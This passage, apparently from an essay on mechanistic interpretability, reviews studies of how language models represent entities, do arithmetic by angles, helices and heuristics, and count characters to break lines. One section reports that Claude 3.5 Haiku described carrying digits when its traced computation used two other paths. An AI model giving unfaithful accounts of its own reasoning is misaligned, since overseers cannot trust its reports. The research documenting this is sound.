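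In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that models don't keep an updated table. Their texts described seven boxes and gave instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. At the end of a text about Box 1, linear probes on CodeLlama 13B predicted whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, but they were less than 30 per cent accurate at identifying which box each mentioned object was in. The model also did not work through the instructions one at a time across its layers. It seemed to gather all the relevant information at once when it reached the name of the box in question.

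The most revealing result was about removal. If an instruction says to take the jar out of Box 2, the model should record that the jar is no longer in that box. Tang and colleagues found that it attaches a "removed" tag to the jar alone, which makes the jar a less likely answer for every box. In the standard test, each object is in only one box, so this shortcut gives the right answers. They predicted three situations in which it would fail, and counted how often the models wrongly left out the object:

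| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and another puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat is a slightly unfair test because a reader might assume that the instruction named the wrong box by mistake, a problem the pill test doesn't have. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag in cases where CodeLlama had failed, the model named the missing hat 66 per cent of the time and the missing pill 73 per cent of the time. Erasing the tag fixed only 24 per cent of the failures with the peach, probably because the model also has to get the two instructions in the right order.

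This is strong evidence for a symbol-level explanation, although the rule itself is flawed. Tang and colleagues inferred "removing an object removes it everywhere" from the model's activations, and the rule predicted mistakes that earlier tests had missed. But CodeLlama didn't make these mistakes every time, and Llama 3.1 70B hardly ever made the one with the peach, so the rule describes a tendency that is weaker in the larger model. The largest models in any of these experiments have about 70 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 may well handle removal correctly, but testing whether they use a better rule would require access to their activations.

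## Evidence for computation that symbols describe poorly

Addition is a good test case for symbol-level explanation because schoolchildren learn a complete set of symbolic rules for it, which a network could also use. The rules work for numbers of any length. In 36 + 59, adding the last digits produces a 1 to carry to the tens, and that 1 is a discrete symbol with a specific function. Researchers have traced several networks that add correctly but apparently don't use these rules. These networks use methods that involve angles, rough sizes and many weak influences.

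### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers return to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest, and it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

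The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this works. A rotation of 370 degrees ends in the same place as one of 10 degrees, so sums above 112 wrap around without an extra step. If the whole circle stands for 113, each unit is about 3.19 degrees, which puts 100 at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. These add up to 477.9 degrees, the same direction as 117.9, which is the angle for 37.

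The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on this circle 38 would score 0.998, which is too close. The network therefore uses five faster circles, on which each unit is worth 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as many degrees, and adds up the scores. For 100 + 50, if all five circles count equally, the scores are:

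| Circle | Direction of 100 + 50 | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 210.3° | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 165.7° | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 152.9° | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 270.8° | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 9.6° | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle 45 does almost exactly as well as 37, but the second and fifth circles rule it out.

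The five circles accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle, and replacing them with the formula did not affect accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues removed all five circles from the network's output, its performance fell to chance.

This explanation meets most standards for a good one: it is short, matches the internal steps, and correctly predicts the effects of changes. The rule it describes operates on angles, which are quantities rather than discrete symbols. Nothing in it corresponds to a digit or a carry, and the answer becomes discrete only at the end, when one number has the highest score. We can write the rule in mathematical symbols, but that doesn't show that the network manipulates symbols, since we can do the same for a planet's orbit.

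*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But in 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that some one-layer transformers use a different method, which they named the Pizza algorithm to distinguish it from the Clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues.

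### Many weak rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J add, subtract, multiply and divide. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers.

Many of these units respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one unit is active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. No single unit identifies 158 as the answer, but many units each raise its score a little, so it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least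 one kind of heuristic.

They then switched off all the units of one kind at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on sums to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. The effect was partial because each sum depends on several heuristics. Switching off the units that matched a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other units.

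Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more heuristics applied, on average, to the sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong than to the sums it got right. They had expected that wrong answers might come from a shortage of relevant heuristics. Instead, the units gave the correct answer a little less total support when the model was wrong. Someone who listed the heuristics without their strengths could not have predicted which sums would go wrong.

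Each heuristic is an if-then rule, so in one way this account is more symbolic than the one about angles. But there are thousands of them, and they only work when their effects add up, like the soft constraints in Smolensky's circuit model. Some of them also leave the hardest part unexplained, because a unit can't respond to an answer between 150 and 180 unless something has already estimated the answer.

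Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the kinds of heuristics themselves, so their habits of thought may have shaped the result. They also note that these models process a number such as 226 as a single token. The school method needs separate digits, so a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, suggest where the estimates come from. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B each represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a kind of helix, with one direction for the size of the number and four circles for its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

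On the circle of 10, 27 is seven-tenths of the way round, at 252 degrees, and 64 is four-tenths of the way round, at 144 degrees. These angles add to 396 degrees, equivalent to 36 degrees, which is one-tenth of the way round and stands for a last digit of 1. On the circle of 100, the angles are 97.2 and 230.4 degrees, and they add to 327.6 degrees, the position of 91. Neither calculation involves a carry, which fits the earlier failure to locate a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations.

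To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it sums with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation vector. At the most effective layer, the real vector for the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. A copy built from only the helix's nine components raised it by 7.21. Nine components chosen by a standard statistical method that assumes no particular shape raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no real effect.

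The helix therefore describes well how GPT-J represents numbers for addition, but it is less complete for other tasks. When the model had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix gave 5.16 and the statistical method gave 6.65, so the vectors must contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

The account of addition is also incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build a helix for the sum and that later layers turn it into an answer, but could not isolate the step that combines the two original helices. They suspect that this step uses trigonometric formulas like those in the modulo-113 network. The evidence is also weakest for the most accurate model they tested. Llama 3.1 8B got 98 per cent of the sums right, but the helix for the sum mattered less in it than in the other two models, which got about 80 per cent.

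Kantamneni and Tegmark say that these models use an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues say that they don't, even though both papers studied two of the same models. Their findings are easier to reconcile than their claims. A unit that is active for answers ending in 3 could be reading the circle of 10, and one that is active for even numbers could be reading the circle of 2. In that case, the helix describes the code the units share, and the heuristics describe how each unit uses it.

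### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The researchers used a substitute network of 30 million units, called latents or sometimes features, only a few of which are active on any one piece of text.

The model uses two parallel paths. In one, latents for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activate a latent for "the sum is near 92". In the other, latents for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 activate a latent for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

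The second path is close to a symbolic rule. The latent for a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model uses the same entry in very different texts. For example, in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the latent helps predict the year of publication, because 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for two 9s, the model's prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

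The first path is harder to describe in symbols, since "near 92" has no sharp boundary. It also replaces the carrying step of the school method, because it supplies the tens digit without any signal from the last digits. A fair summary of the whole computation is "estimate the sum, look up its last digit, and choose the nearest number that fits". People can easily understand and use this rule, although schools don't teach it.

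### What the model writes about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

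The model's description is a symbol-level explanation that predicts the right answer to every sum but fails as an account of the steps. If an experimenter replaced the latent for a 6 and a 9 with one for a 1 and a 2, a model that carries would answer 83, because there would be nothing to carry. A model that uses the two paths should answer 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92. The swap in the journal reference can't distinguish between the two accounts, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1.

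Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is a different case, because the model also reads the steps it has written. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and then the answer, those words may help produce the answer. One can test this by changing 15 to 14 in the text. If the answer changes from 95 to 94, the written step had an effect. If the answer stays the same, the model may have computed it another way.

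Lindsey and colleagues say that written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside a model. A single addition problem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Their tracing method can't easily measure the frequency, since it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For now, it is best to treat a model's account of its own reasoning as a hypothesis about the mechanism that is easy to obtain but needs the same tests as any other.

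### Counting along a curve

The clearest example of continuous computation in a language model comes from breaking lines in text with a fixed width. A simple symbolic rule for this task is to start a new line if the number of characters already on the current line plus the number in the next word exceeds the width. For example, if the width is 50 characters and the line already has 42, a 10-character word must go on the next line.

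Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well, although it receives tokens rather than characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that it tracks the same quantities as the rule and represents each one as a position on a curve. When they averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that lay almost entirely in six dimensions.

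A curve makes sense as a compromise. A straight line holding all 150 counts would have to be very long, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions for this one quantity. A curve through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without taking up much room.

The curve also makes the count easy to compare with the line width, which has a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the end of an earlier line when the current line is nearly full. A single head can give almost the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the model combines several heads with different offsets to locate the end of the line accurately.

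Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum is enough to decide whether the word fits. On real text, a rule of this kind scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the curve matters by changing the model's position on it. When they substituted the average activations for a different count, using only the six dimensions, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. They also used their account to find text that disrupts this prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks a position in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the end of the previous line, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.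 Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The symbolic rule describes the task correctly, but this mistake could not have been predicted from it.

### What happens when the curve is cut up

We can also describe the same count with ten latents, each active over part of the curve. One covers roughly 35 to 55 characters, and another covers 45 to 65. If we treat them as symbols that are either present or absent, then when both are present we know only that the count is between 45 and 55. We can locate it much more precisely from their relative strengths. When Gurnee and colleagues kept the strengths, the ten latents reproduced the whole curve closely, with slight kinks.

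So cutting up the curve loses little accuracy if the pieces keep their strengths, but it makes the description more complicated. A single rotation of the curve becomes a long list of interactions between latents for counts and latents for widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Both descriptions are true of the model, but the geometric one makes it much easier to see why the method works for any line width.

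The discrete description still had an important advantage because a computer could find it automatically. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone, but they made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for until they used the latents. They also relied entirely on latents for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting the next word. Geometry helps most when the researcher already suspects that a model is tracking some measurable quantity.

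### How researchers find and label latents

The standard tool for finding latents is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy another network's activation vectors. It is meant to separate the overlapping directions that superposition produces. It has many more units than the vector it copies, but training discourages it from using more than a few at once. If *h* is the original vector and *ĥ* is the copy, training tries to minimise

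(size of *h* − *ĥ*)² + λ × (total activity of the latents).

The copy is a sum of fixed directions, one for each latent, each multiplied by how active its latent is. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy.

Anthropic's tracing work uses a variant called a transcoder. Each transformer layer contains a network of units, called an MLP, that processes the vector at each position separately. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

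To label a latent, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a short description. A common way to score the label is to give it to another language model, ask that model to predict where the latent will be active in new texts, and compare the predictions with where it is actually active. A good score means that the label describes what activates the latent, but doesn't show how the latent affects the network's computation.

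A latent's role can be hard to identify from the examples that activate it. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that seemed loosely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. They could identify the latents' roles only after testing them on specially made texts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break study on openly available models and found that automatic labels often missed what the latents did in counting. The latent for adding a 6 and a 9 would probably be hard to identify too, because it is active on tables of astronomical measurements and on academic references, and a reader might not notice that both involve addition.

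With good labels and tests, some latents behave much like symbols. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which help produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas, so the two-step explanation is true but incomplete.

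A given set of latents also isn't guaranteed to be the right one. Hu and colleagues point to evidence that sparse autoencoders don't divide a model's activity in a unique way. If researchers train several on the same model, individual latents can differ, although the larger regions of activation space they cover tend to recur. Some entries in a list of named concepts may therefore depend on the particular training run.

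Transcoders can also get the sequence of steps wrong. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy network whose true mechanism was known. Transcoders that span several layers could replace a chain of steps with a sum of direct ones, and the usual penalty on active latents encouraged this. In the Dallas example, this error would leave out Texas. The post gives only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models, but the possibility is still a good reason to test every proposed chain on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with California.

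### How much the latents leave out

Running a model on a set of latents alone is the most direct way to measure what the latents miss. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a transcoder with 10 million latents and left the attention heads unchanged. The altered model chose the same next token as the original only 50 per cent of the time.

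Agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher than that figure, because the test left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. Larger transcoders also did better than smaller ones. But the altered model kept all of the original's attention heads, so the test covered only part of the mechanism.

When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular text, they add a correction to each layer so that the output matches exactly. These corrections have no interpretation. Including them is more honest than leaving them out, because they show where the explanation is incomplete, but the output would match exactly however little the latents explained.

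The explanation that remains is long. Even for a brief text, the full diagram can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine-tenths of its latents and other elements, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. This often leaves hundreds of elements and tens of thousands of connections, which a researcher then groups by hand into a simple picture such as the two paths to 95. The diagram also doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did, and it applies to only one text.

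### Better tools or acceptable noise

Defenders of simple explanations can reply that the unexplained part of a network's computation will shrink as tools improve. For example, networks learned multiplication modulo a prime number as well as they learned addition, but their solutions for multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once. Earlier researchers concluded that the networks multiplied by a different method that was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent use of every frequency to the researchers' choice of mathematical tool, which suited addition but not multiplication.

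The right method is to write each number as a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, just as 12 does. In these terms, the network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies by adding angles.

This is strong evidence that a network can look inexplicable merely because researchers are using the wrong vocabulary. But the better vocabulary came from number theory, and it moved the explanation further from everyday concepts. The explanation in the line-break study shifted similarly, from named latents to rotating curves. These cases are better evidence that networks have short explanations than that those explanations will be symbolic.

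Another reply is that a good explanation should ignore some of what a network does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about theories of how networks learn. It argues that a theory should give up detail for insight, because a map as detailed as the world would be too big to be useful. The modulo-113 network shows that leaving out detail can also be right when explaining a mechanism. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the network's output except the five circles, its error fell by 70 per cent, so the parts the explanation left out had been making the network slightly worse.

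In the 18-layer language model, by contrast, removing what the latents left out spoiled half of the answers. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly, so every disagreement by the altered model was an error. If the latents had left out only noise, removing it should not have done this much damage. Some of the damage may come from small errors that build up from layer to layer and not from missing concepts, and a better transcoder might avoid it. But anyone who thinks the omitted part is noise can run the same test as Nanda and colleagues, by removing it and checking whether the network gets worse.
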